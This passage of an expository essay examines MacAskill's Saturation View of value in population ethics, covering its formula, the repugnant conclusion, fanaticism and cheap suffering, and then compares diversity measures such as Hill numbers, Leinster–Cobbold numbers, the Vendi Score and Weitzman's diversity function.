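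Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that Unification has implausible implications. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so the copying would be harmless in that respect. It seems far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already, and Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any new pleasure or pain.

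Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers misread the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is 2.7. We can trust our reading because accurate readings are much more common. If identical experiences counted only once, there would be about as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and our reading would no longer be evidence of the true temperature.

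The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification in *One Self* (1990). He asks you to imagine lying unconscious next to a duplicate while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any single step, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that two identical streams of experience can exist throughout, whatever we decide about who is where.

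If Unification were true, a universe of identical blissful minds would contain only one blissful experience. This removes the reason to make exact copies but does little to encourage variety. MacAskill considered basing his view on Unification but decided against it because its ideal future contains a huge number of lives that differ only in trivial details. With the values from the three-kinds example, 100 exact copies of A would be worth 10 in total, while 100 versions of A with different background shades could be worth about 1,000.

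The Saturation View treats exact copies and near-copies almost alike. If one A worth 10 already exists, the views differ over what another token adds:

| View | Exact copy of A | A with one background shade changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear total with Duplication | 10 | about 10 |
| Linear total with Unification | 0 | about 10 |
| Saturation View, few As so far | almost 10 | almost 10 |
| Saturation View, vast numbers of As | almost 0 | almost 0 |

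The Saturation View is about how much experiences are worth rather than how many there are, so someone can accept Duplication and still think the trillionth copy of an experience adds less value than the first.

### The structure of the Saturation View

MacAskill published the Saturation View as a draft in April 2026. It grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and the two plan to turn it into a joint academic paper. An earlier version discounted each experience according to how similar it was to others, but MacAskill found serious problems with that approach.

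The published view compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a color wheel under an array of lights. Each good experience brightens its own point and the points nearby. The brighter a point already is, the less another experience adds, and no point can exceed a maximum brightness. Forethought builds this into a formula from the following parts:

- Types (the view's word for kinds) form a space. Any two types s and t have a distance d(s, t), and a measure μ gives the size of each region of the space.
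- A world is a finite list of tokens. Token i has a type tᵢ and a welfare level uᵢ, and welfare is not part of the type.
- The reach R is the distance at which a token stops affecting other types. It can be larger for tokens with more welfare, but it never exceeds a fixed limit.
- A falloff function κ equals 1 at the token's own type and drops to 0 at the edge of its reach.
- The intensity at a type s is the total welfare at and around s, with each token's contribution reduced by the falloff.
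- The saturation function φ turns intensity into brightness. It starts at 0, rises ever more slowly, and approaches 1.
- The cap C(s) is the most value available at s. The caps over the whole space add up to a finite total.

For tokens with positive welfare, the intensity at s is

I⁺(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s)/R(uᵢ)).

Tokens with negative welfare produce a separate intensity I⁻(s) in the same way, using the size of their welfare. The value of the world is

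V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

In words, we add up the brightness of good experiences over the whole space, weighted by the caps, and subtract the brightness of bad ones. To give priority to the worse off, we can replace uᵢ with a concave function of it.

Each point's intensity includes contributions from its neighbors, so a trivial change to an experience barely affects which region gains intensity. A serial number that makes no difference to the experience has no effect.

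### A map with nine cells

Forethought illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent kinds of experience whose welfare is either at least 0.01 or at most −0.01. The center cell represents a kind whose welfare is always between those two values. The welfare of a token of an outer kind is divided equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A token of the center kind affects only its own cell. Every cell has a cap of 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

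Suppose a world contains two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6 and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Red is in a corner, purple is on the edge next to it, and turquoise is in another corner.

1. The red tokens have a total welfare of 8. A corner kind affects four cells, so each of those cells receives 2.
2. An edge kind affects six cells, so purple adds 1 to each of six cells, including all four that red affects.
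3. Four cells now have a positive intensity of 3 and a brightness of 0.75. Two have an intensity of 1 and a brightness of 0.5. The positive total is 3 + 1 = 4.
4. Turquoise gives four cells a negative intensity of 1 and a brightness of 0.5, for a negative total of 2. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

A monoculture of an edge kind can brighten six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains. A monoculture of a corner kind can brighten only four, so its value stays below 4. A varied world can brighten all nine cells, so its value can approach 9.

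However, two kinds are enough to do this in the toy model, because two on opposite edges cover the whole grid. A total welfare of 600 scores about 5.94 if all of it comes from one edge kind and about 8.85 if two opposite edge kinds each supply half. In the full theory, MacAskill expects each kind to cover only a tiny part of the space, so a world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience to come close to the maximum.

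### The three kinds as points on a map

To apply the view to the three-kinds example, we can treat A, B and C as the only points in the space, each with a cap of 1. Suppose the reach is 1 and the falloff is a straight line, so that a token's effect on another kind is proportional to their similarity. Suppose also that φ(x) = x/(x + 100), so a point is half as bright as it can be when its intensity is 100. The intensities are then

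- 10a + 8.1b at A,
- 9a + 9b at B,
- 8c at C.

An A brightens B's point as much as a B does and brightens A's point more, so the agent never makes a B. Its best world contains about 59 As and 41 Cs and scores 2.46, compared with 1.81 for 100 As. Under the square-root objective, the agent made 33 Bs. Sorting the kinds into groups also reduced the number of Bs, but a fourth kind that resembled both A and C didn't fit well in any group, whereas with graded distances it goes between them.

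The answer still depends on how we draw the map. A has an advantage over C because it brightens two points. If we decide that A and B are so alike that each should get half of a single cap, the best world has about 48 As and 52 Cs. Listing more near-copies of A at full value would enlarge A's share of the map, much as extra labels raised the score under the square root. We therefore have to justify the measure and the caps as carefully as the distances.

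The speed of saturation matters too. If a point reached half its maximum brightness at an intensity of 10,000 instead of 100, the agent would make 100 As.

### How the view avoids the repugnant conclusion

The usual argument for the repugnant conclusion is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. We start with a population of excellent lives, make everyone in it slightly better off and add a vast number of lives barely worth living. This seems to make the world no worse. We then equalize welfare and raise the average a little, which seems to make the world better. Everyone now has a life barely worth living, yet the world seems better than the one we started with.

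On the Saturation View, the second step holds only if it leaves the types unchanged. In Forethought's nine-cell example, the first world has 10⁴⁹ tokens of each outer kind, all with welfare 10, so its value is extremely close to 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ center tokens with welfare 0.001 makes it slightly better. But nobody can then equalize welfare at a barely positive level, because the outer kinds can't have barely positive welfare. A world of barely good experiences contains only the center kind, and its value stays below 1.

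Diminishing returns alone wouldn't produce this result. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter asks why value should have a ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. Without a ceiling, enough barely good lives could still outweigh any number of excellent ones, although it might take exponentially more of them.

A ceiling isn't enough either. Suppose the eight outer kinds could have a welfare of 0.001. A large enough population of these experiences could then brighten all nine cells as much as we like, so for any world of excellent experiences, some world of barely good ones would be better. To prevent this, the Saturation View adds an assumption called low-welfare confinement, which says that the upper limit on the value barely good experiences can produce is strictly lower than the limit for better experiences. This could hold because barely good experiences occupy a small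 region, because the caps there are low, or because they are sparse and reach only a short distance.

In further defense of this assumption, MacAskill observes that the range of barely positive welfare levels is tiny compared with the range above it. But because welfare is not part of a type, a narrow range of welfare levels doesn't imply few types. Bike rides, meals and conversations can all be barely good, and they are quite different from one another.

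Parfit's "rollercoaster" lives are another problem for the Saturation View. They contain wonderful joys and terrible pains that almost cancel out, so they can include the full range of experiences and still be barely worth living. If the view applies to whole lives, its defenders have to deny that such lives are varied in the relevant sense. If it applies to individual experiences, as MacAskill prefers, a vast population of rollercoaster lives could be better than a population of excellent ones. Their joys could cover most of the range of possible experiences, while their pains would subtract little if they were all alike. This conclusion doesn't seem repugnant to MacAskill, who is commissioning research into what other people think.

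The view also accepts many particular cases of the repugnant conclusion if saturation sets in only at enormous numbers. While value is still almost linear, a large enough number of barely good lives can outweigh a small number of excellent ones. The view avoids the conclusion only for populations large and varied enough to come near the ceiling. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) prove a similar result for older views on which each additional person matters less as the population grows. If these views also approve of adding very well-off people to the actual world, they rank some populations of barely good lives above particular populations of excellent ones. The proof doesn't cover views on which adding a good life always improves a finite world, so it doesn't apply to the Saturation View.

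### Bets on tiny probabilities

An objective is fanatical if, for any certain good and any tiny chance, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that chance of winning it is better than the certain good. Total utilitarianism combined with expected value maximization is fanatical because there is no limit to how much welfare the prize could contain.

The Saturation View avoids fanaticism because its caps add up to a finite maximum value, Vmax. If an outcome worth V(B) is guaranteed, no gamble between a prize and nothing can be better when the chance of winning is below V(B)/Vmax. In the nine-cell model, where Vmax is 9, a guaranteed value of 6 is better than any such gamble with less than a two-thirds chance of winning.

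The ceiling also helps answer an argument that leads to fanaticism through small steps. Most people would accept a 0.1% risk of ending up with nothing in return for ten times as much welfare. If they accept the same trade 50,000 times, they are left with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Forethought replies that the trades stop being worthwhile once the larger prize consists mostly of near-copies. With a single cell and φ(x) = x/(x + 1), an agent would accept the trade from an intensity of 1 to 10, then to 100 and then to 1,000. It would refuse the next trade, because the cell has a brightness of 0.9990 at 1,000, while a 99.9% chance of an intensity of 10,000 is worth only 0.9989.

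This stopping point is better justified than a rule to ignore small probabilities. But MacAskill has to stipulate that the caps add up to a finite total. If there are infinitely many distinct kinds, the caps must shrink towards zero for most of them. Someone who thinks new kinds of wonderful experience will always be worth having has no reason to accept that.

Because of the ceiling, even an enormous benefit adds almost nothing in a region that is nearly full, and it may not outweigh a small harm in a much emptier one. MacAskill therefore gives up the principle that some fixed benefit is always large enough to outweigh a small harm to someone badly off. He keeps a weaker version that applies when the benefit falls in a region with enough room left.

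### Choosing the map to fit the answers

Forethought describes distance, size and reach as structures that "generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which worlds are better). MacAskill leaves open whether these structures could rest on an independent notion of similarity. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the map therefore rests on the moral intuitions of MacAskill and his collaborators rather than on independent facts about the world.

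Any moral theory has to be tested against moral judgments, and the arguments of Goodman and Watanabe suggest that no neutral map is available. MacAskill can fairly say that the map is meant to represent variety worth having. But the view has many adjustable parts, and a theorist can set the distances, reach and caps after seeing which conclusions they lead to. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion would be stronger evidence for the view if people first drew the map from judgments about variety alone and then found that it blocked that conclusion.

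Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter asks how finely the map should divide experiences. On a coarse map, a life that includes friendship, love, sport, scholarship and art already covers most of the important regions, so copying it forever would lose little. On a very fine map, the life of a monkish painter who makes only one kind of picture adds something new, but so does every other small rearrangement of a life, and the view might favor accumulating such rearrangements.

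This question is more pressing when the view is applied to experiences rather than lives. In the nine-cell model, suppose everyone lives the same life, which contains one experience of each outer kind. As more copies of that life are added, the total value approaches 9. This is Homogeneity, which the view was supposed to rank below Variety. If each experience reaches only a tiny part of the space, as MacAskill expects, a single ordinary life can't cover much of it, and copying that life leaves the rest uncovered. But a life long enough to include trillions of trillions of kinds of experience would still be worth copying.

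### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the Saturation View is how it treats very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, once enough of it exists, more of the same kind hardly matters.

In the nine-cell model, suppose a corner kind of suffering already has an intensity of 999 in each of its four cells. Its brightness in each cell is then 0.999, so any amount of additional suffering of that kind can subtract at most another 0.004 in total. A single center experience with welfare 0.005 adds almost 0.005 if no positive experience has yet brightened the center. Adding that one barely good experience along with a trillion more sufferers of that kind would therefore be better than doing nothing.

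One commenter argues that, under the Saturation View, if many people have already had lives of bliss but nobody has tasted anything like an M&M, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving bliss to any number of people whose lives are not worth living. Bostrom found it hard to believe that an exact copy elsewhere could make torture any less wrong. Under the Saturation View, a single copy makes almost no difference, but with enough copies, further torture would barely reduce the world's value. Critics have the same worry about farm animals, because billions of them suffer in similar ways.

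MacAskill considers letting suffering add up without limit while happiness saturates. Additional suffering would then never stop mattering. But this asymmetry could let the prospect of extreme suffering, however unlikely, dominate every decision. A vast enough number of barely bad lives could also outweigh any amount of bliss. In MacAskill's example, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an extremely small chance of enough barely bad lives.

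Another option gives suffering a higher ceiling than happiness. A large and varied enough population of sufferers would then outweigh any possible amount of happiness, and MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a fault. But a higher ceiling only delays the point at which additional suffering adds little to the total badness.

Forethought also suggests that people who deny that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones could treat all bad experiences as a single type. But if the badness of suffering still had a ceiling, this would make the problem worse, because every kind of suffering would count toward the same ceiling.

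MacAskill's main defense is that the alternatives are no better. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or take an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. Any view that limits badness and maximizes expected value will recommend the second option if there is enough existing suffering. We must therefore accept that extra suffering can count for almost nothing, accept fanaticism about suffering, or stop maximizing expected value. Setting the limit astronomically high would confine the first problem to extreme cases but wouldn't remove it.

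*The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety can encourage a wider range of good and bad experiences at the expense of stability and tranquility. This gives people who prioritize preventing suffering another reason for concern.

### Twins and unusual people

If similar lives add less value, people with unusual lives seem to matter more. One commenter, whose identical twin has had very similar experiences, asks whether this gives them less moral worth. If the view is applied to whole lives, it could favor giving a small benefit to someone with an unusual life over giving a larger benefit to a worse-off person whose life resembles many others.

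This is a major reason MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences. An eccentric person and a conventional one both feel relief when a headache ends, so helping either of them adds value in much the same region of possible experiences. Applying the view to experiences reduces the bias, but doesn't remove it for people whose experiences are themselves unusual.

If saturation is slow, a second identical life adds almost as much as the first. Suppose one type reaches half its maximum brightness only after a trillion identical lives. With φ(x) = x/(x + 10¹²), the second life adds less than the first by only about two parts in a trillion.

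A related worry is that the view favors inequality. If a billion people have equally good, similar lives, it might seem best to give all spare resources to a few of them, because the world has no wealthy tycoons yet. Forethought answers that becoming better off doesn't change someone's type, so greater welfare alone adds no variety. If the types stay fixed, inequality is never an improvement, and under a version that gives priority to the worse off, it is a loss. An unequal world can still be better if its inhabitants have more varied experiences, just as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal world without any.

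### Distant lives and infinite worlds

Anyone who values variety has to give up some separability, but the Saturation View gives up less than many alternatives. If two populations brighten none of the same regions, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Under most other non-additive views, this is almost never true. Even when populations overlap, their combined value is close to that sum if saturation is slow.

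The saturation function can be nearly straight until it approaches its limit. Forethought gives the example φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). When k is 10, it differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 at half its maximum. MacAskill compares total utilitarianism to Newton's physics, which works well until conditions become extreme.

These assumptions make the view less strange but also less useful to anyone who wants variety on an ordinary scale. In the three-kinds example, an agent with slow saturation and limited resources makes only As. Large background populations could have a similar effect, as they did under the square-root objective.

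The Saturation View can compare some infinite worlds. For example, an infinite monoculture improves if someone adds a finite number of very different lives. But MacAskill acknowledges that our universe may well be infinite and already full in every region, in which case nothing anyone did could change its value. Bostrom raises a similar objection to Unification, which implies that nobody in an infinite universe could cause a new experience.

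One reply is to accept that a full world is perfect and can't improve. MacAskill leans towards another, which measures intensity with hyperreal numbers. These extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small quantities, so one more good experience in a full region still adds an infinitely small amount of value. One technical drawback is that some comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice, but Forethought argues that this affects only ties between worlds with the same ordinary score. If our universe is already full, though, every decision we face is such a tie. The formal version of the view also defines worlds as finite lists, so its extension to infinite worlds is less complete than the rest of the theory.

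### How much of the map a human-like future could cover

The ceiling on each region explains MacAskill's claim that even a joyful and diverse future could miss most of what is valuable if every life in it were human-like. If human-like experiences can account for only 1% of the total value on the map, a future made up only of them can't exceed 1% of the maximum, even if it includes every good experience a human-like mind could have.

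This claim depends on the size of the human-like region, which MacAskill doesn't estimate. That region might be tiny on a map based on the physical possibilities for minds, but love, friendship, discovery and art might fill most of a map based on the differences people care about. Under the same formula, a varied human future would be close to worthless compared with the best possible one on the first map, and close to ideal on the second.

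## Ecological measures: from Shannon entropy to Hill numbers

The Saturation View needs a map of every possible kind before it can score a world. Ecologists usually work with only a list of the species living together in a place, which they call a community, and each species' share of the individuals.

Species richness is the number of species present, regardless of how common each one is. A species with one member counts as much as a species with a million.

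Shannon entropy measures how uncertain we are about the species of an individual drawn at random. If pᵢ is the share of species i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the species when the questions are chosen efficiently.

The Simpson index is the chance that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species, Σ pᵢ². It falls as diversity rises, so ecologists often subtract it from one to get the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that the two individuals belong to different species.

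*Definitions of Biodiversity and Measures of Its Value* (Simpson 2002, not the Simpson who gave the index its name) classes both indices as measures of relative abundance. They suit questions about how a whole ecosystem performs, which can depend on how common each species is as well as on which species are present. Someone searching for a single useful plant has more reason to ask how different the candidates are.

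### Why entropy is a poor unit of diversity

Suppose one forest has eight equally common species and another has sixteen. The ecologist Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that the second forest is twice as diverse in virtually any biological context. But its base-2 entropy is 4, compared with 3 for the first, so treating entropy as the amount of diversity would make it only a third more diverse. Jost compares this to confusing a sphere's radius with its volume. The radius ranks spheres correctly by size, but using it in place of the volume in engineering equations would give dangerously wrong answers.

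By the same reasoning, two communities of equal size and diversity that share no species should together score twice as high as either one alone. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 others in Indonesia. Pooling them raises entropy (in natural logarithms) by 18%, from 3.91 to 4.61, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.98 to 0.99. Some ecologists had measured how similar communities are by dividing the average community's index by the pooled index. With the Gini–Simpson index, this method rates the two sets of birds as 99% similar, although they share no species.

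The error also occurs in field data. For butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rain forest, this method gave a similarity of 95%, although the average species was more than 30 times as common in one layer as in the other. When Jost converted the index into a number of species before calculating the similarity, the figure fell to 59%, close to the minimum of 50% for two equal communities with no species in common.

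An agent that wanted only diversity would choose the same mixture whether it measured diversity by entropy or by the corresponding number of equally common species, because the two rise together. The choice of measure matters when the agent trades diversity against something else. An agent that multiplies average value by entropy would give up at most 15% of that value to go from 50 equally common species to 100, while one that multiplies by the number of species would give up as much as half.

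### Hill numbers

Jost's conversion asks how many equally common species would produce the same index. With D equally common species, entropy is ln D, so a community with entropy H has a diversity of e^H. The Simpson index of D equally common species is 1/D, so the corresponding diversity is 1/Σ pᵢ². The result is the effective number of species. Almost every common index leads to a case of one formula, the Hill number of order q:

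D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The order q sets how much weight common species get. At q = 0, every species present counts equally. Orders below 1 favor rare species out of proportion to their numbers, while orders above 1 favor common ones. At q = 1, each species counts in proportion to its share. The formula is undefined there because it divides by zero, but its limit as q approaches 1 is e^H.

For shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the calculation goes as follows:

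1. At q = 0, each share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the effective number is 3.
2. At q = 1, the entropy is about 0.64, and e^0.64 is about 1.9.
3. At q = 2, the squared shares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and 1/0.66 is about 1.5.

As q grows without limit, only the commonest species matters, and the effective number approaches 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Shares | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
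| 80%, 10%, 10% | 3 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Whether 80/10/10 is more diverse than 50/50 depends on the order q. According to *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019), the ranking reverses at an order of about 0.85. The last row shows the world of 98 As, one B and one C. At order 0, this world is as diverse as an even split among the three types, but at order 2 the B and C add almost nothing to its diversity.

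Such reversals are common in nature. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, describe a Caribbean reef where surveyors found three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996. But the remaining species were more evenly balanced, so at every order from 1 upwards the reef's diversity had risen by the equivalent of two or three species. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, at least 53 of the 120 pairs swap places in the diversity ranking at some order. Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting diversity against q and comparing the curves. This doesn't work for an agent with an objective, because curves that cross don't determine which world it should choose.

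Hill numbers also separate variety within places from variety between them. At order 1, total diversity is the diversity within a typical place multiplied by the effective number of distinct places. If ten equal planets each hold half As and half Cs, the diversity within each planet is 2 and the effective number of distinct planets is 1, so the total is 2 × 1 = 2. If five planets hold only As and five hold only Cs, the total is 1 × 2 = 2. An agent that maximizes total diversity is indifferent between these universes, so it could build the same mixed village everywhere, just as an additive agent might.

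### Adding similarity

Hill numbers treat any two species as wholly distinct, as the Dixit–Stiglitz function does any two products. An even mix of A and its near-copy B therefore scores 2, the same as an even mix of A and C.

Rao's quadratic entropy, which the statistician C. R. Rao proposed in 1982, corrects this. It is the average distance between two individuals drawn at random:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ.

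If every two different species are at distance 1, Q is the Gini–Simpson index. With equal shares of A, B and C, each pair of different kinds is drawn with probability 2/9, so Q is 2/9 × (0.1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.47. The average similarity is 1 − Q, about 0.53, and its reciprocal gives an effective number of about 1.9 instead of 3.

Leinster and Cobbold extend this calculation to every order. They first find how ordinary each kind is, meaning its average similarity to an individual drawn at random:

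oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between kinds i and j. Diversity of order q is then

D_q = (Σ pᵢ oᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)),

which is one divided by a kind of average ordinariness. If different kinds have no similarity, oᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill number. In the even three-way split, A and B each have an ordinariness of 0.63 and C has 0.33. The effective number is about 2.05 at order 0, 1.96 at order 1 and 1.88 at order 2.

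| World | Rao's Q | Order 2, ignoring similarity | Order 2, with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 98 A, 1 B, 1 C | 0.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 50 A, 50 B | 0.05 | 2 | 1.05 |
| A third each | 0.47 | 3 | 1.88 |
| 50 A, 50 C | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

Dropping B altogether makes the even split more diverse at order 2, because two thirds of its tokens were near-copies of one another.

Accounting for similarity between species can also reverse a comparison in field data. Leinster and Cobbold looked at six butterfly species in the Ecuadorian rain forest. The canopy was at least as diverse as the understory at every order when they treated all six species as unrelated, but the understory became more diverse at orders above about 1 when they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, because 72% of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus.

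Accounting for similarity also makes it harder to raise the score by inventing labels. Suppose three unrelated species have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and a taxonomist splits the largest into two equal species. If the new species count as unrelated, diversity of order ∞ rises from 1.67 to 3.33. If they have a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75.

Someone still has to supply the similarities, and they depend on what is being compared. Two strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across the whole genome but may differ greatly in the part that the immune system recognizes. Leinster and Cobbold accept that this makes diversity subjective, and they regard the flexibility as an advantage. When diversity is used as an objective, the flexibility also makes results arbitrary. For example, Leinster and Cobbold suggest turning distances into similarities with the formula e^(−ud),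 where u is a constant. Setting u to 1 gives the even three-way split an effective number of 1.43 at order 2 instead of 1.88, although the distances haven't changed.

### One mixture that is best at every order

If different orders rank worlds differently, an agent told to maximize diversity would seem to need a value for q first. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, prove that it doesn't. For any finite list of kinds, at least one mixture has the greatest diversity at every order, and that greatest value is the same at every order. The theorem has these conditions:

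- Similarity is symmetric, so A is as similar to B as B is to A.
- No similarity is negative, and every kind has some similarity to itself.
- The agent can choose any shares it likes.

The proof depends on how ordinary the kinds in a mixture are:

1. A mixture's diversity falls as q rises, unless all the kinds in it are equally ordinary. In that case, its diversity is the same at every order.
2. At any order between 0 and 1, the kinds in the best mixture must be equally ordinary. Otherwise, moving a little of the share from the most ordinary kind to the least ordinary would raise the score.
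3. As q rises from there, this mixture keeps its score and no other mixture's score goes up, so nothing overtakes it. Repeating the argument from starting orders closer and closer to 0 yields one mixture that is best at all of them.

In the three-kinds example, the best mixture is about 26% A, 26% B and 49% C. Each kind then has an ordinariness of about 0.49, and the effective number is 2.05 at every order. Leinster and Meckes similarly find that the best mixture for a pond with two similar species of frog and one of newt is about 48% newts.

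The theorem means that a pure diversity objective doesn't require an arbitrary choice of q, as long as the agent can reach the best mixture. If only the 80/10/10 and 50/50 mixtures are available, for example, the agent still needs a value of q to choose between them. The best mixture can also leave out some kinds, which may not be what the designer wanted.

The theorem also requires similarities to be symmetric. Suppose kind A has a similarity of 0.5 to kind B, but B has a similarity of 0 to A. The most diverse mixture is then half A and half B at order 2, but one third A and two thirds B at order ∞. People's similarity judgments are often asymmetric. For example, people tend to rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A designer who took similarities from surveys would therefore have to make them symmetric before relying on the theorem.

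Finding the best mixture can be slow. The general method checks every subset of the kinds, so each extra kind doubles the work. Leinster and Meckes report solving cases with 25 kinds in a few seconds on a laptop, but they show that the general problem is at least as hard as some problems with no known fast method. A fast method exists when the similarities come from a family tree.

### The Vendi Score

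The outputs of a generative model don't come sorted into species. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that requires only a sample of outputs and a way to score how similar any two of them are:

1. Put the similarities among n outputs into an n-by-n table, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues. These are n numbers that add up to 1, and they describe how the sample is spread over independent directions of variation.
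3. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, and raise e to the power of their Shannon entropy.

The score is 1 if all n outputs are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar. For one A, one B and one C, the eigenvalues are about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03, and the score is 2.16. The Leinster–Cobbold number of order 1 agrees with the score at both extremes but can differ in between. For this sample, it is 1.96.

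Friedman and Dieng used the Vendi Score to study mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many possible answers. They tested two image generators on a dataset with 1,000 classes of image. Both produced every class, so counting classes could not distinguish them, but their Vendi Scores were 867 and 747, compared with 944 for the original images. In another test, a molecule generator that produced many exact duplicates ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi Score.

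The score also has an order q. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these are sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates and memorized training data.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of the open language model Olmo 3. The base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers. After the further training that makes a model helpful, the number fell to about 1.8, and to 1.3 on grade-school mathematics. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) applies the score to conversations among language models that last 1,000 rounds. Ten blocks of text from early in a conversation were worth about 7.2 distinct ones, and ten from late in a conversation about 7.0, so the drop on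 this measure was small. *VendiRL* (2025) uses the score in reinforcement learning, for agents meant to learn varied skills.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, doubt that any of these measures is reliable. They set three conditions for a measure on a fixed number of items: it should rise when items move apart, it should rise when a duplicate is replaced with any non-duplicate, and it should change continuously. None of the existing measures they checked meets all three. In one of their examples, three items lie on a circle, and moving the third further from both of the others lowers the Vendi Score from 1.94 to 1.92. The score falls because it reflects independent directions, and two items approaching opposite ends of one line come closer to sharing a direction.

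The Leinster–Cobbold numbers fail in a different way, because they can rise when one item becomes a copy of another. Suppose three items lie in order along a circle, with the second near the third. Turning the second into a copy of the third raises the effective number of order 2 from 1.53 to 1.70, because the second item is now further from the first. That may be acceptable to someone who wants two clearly different things, but not to someone who objects to copies. Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that meet all three conditions, but both are too slow to compute in practice.

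### Quantity and quality

All these numbers depend only on shares and similarities. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity doesn't change. In the three-kinds example, one A and one C are as diverse as 50 of each, so an agent that wanted only diversity could leave 98 units of resource unused.

The indices also don't measure how good the members of a collection are. Fifty As and 50 Cs have an effective number of 2, and so do 50 As and 50 episodes of agony, if the agony is nothing like A. Friedman and Dieng warn that a model can get a high Vendi Score by producing random noise, and recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. Baum and Owe report a similar objection from the philosophers Bouville and Sarkar, that more sickness and poverty would increase diversity in a population where most people are healthy and wealthy.

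A fall in diversity can be an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for short stories, further training cut the effective number of distinct stories from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the later models' stories more than 97% of the time. On tasks where answers could be checked, some of the lost variety was mistakes. When they compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions, so on the latter the models had mostly lost good answers.

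*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2024) multiplies the Vendi Score by the average quality of the items. In tasks that included finding drugs and materials, search methods based on this product increased the number of effective discoveries by 70% to 170% over the methods they were compared with. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the product is meaningful only if average quality isn't negative, since adding variety would otherwise lower the score.

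When quality is included, the choice of order matters again. Suppose the agent in the three-kinds example maximizes average value multiplied by the Leinster–Cobbold number. At order 2, it makes about 40 As, 13 Bs and 47 Cs. At order 0, where a single token is enough for a kind to count, it makes 96 As, 3 Bs and 1 C.

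## Weitzman's diversity function and the Noah's Ark problem

Hill numbers depend on how common each species is. Conservationists with too little money often face the cruder question of whether a species will exist at all. Many say they want to preserve as much diversity as possible. In *On Diversity*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1992) asked what function they would be maximizing, and built one from the distances between pairs of things.

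### Distance to the nearest relative

A natural measure of what a new kind adds to a collection is its distance from the existing member it most resembles. An exact copy then adds nothing. But the total can depend on the order in which we add things. For example, suppose three points lie on a road at 0, 1 and 3 kilometers. If we start with the points at 0 and 1, which are 1 kilometer apart, the point at 3 adds its distance of 2 from the nearer one, for a total of 3. If we start with the points at 0 and 3, which are 3 kilometers apart, the point at 1 adds 1, for a total of 4.

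Weitzman's function uses the order that gives the largest total. The diversity V of a set S is

V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where d(i, S without i) is the distance from i to the nearest of the other members. For each member, we add its distance from the rest to the diversity of the rest, and then we keep the largest result. The calculation needs a starting value for a single kind, which is 0 in the three-kinds example:

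1. A and B together score 0.1, because that is the distance between them. A and C score 1, and so do B and C.
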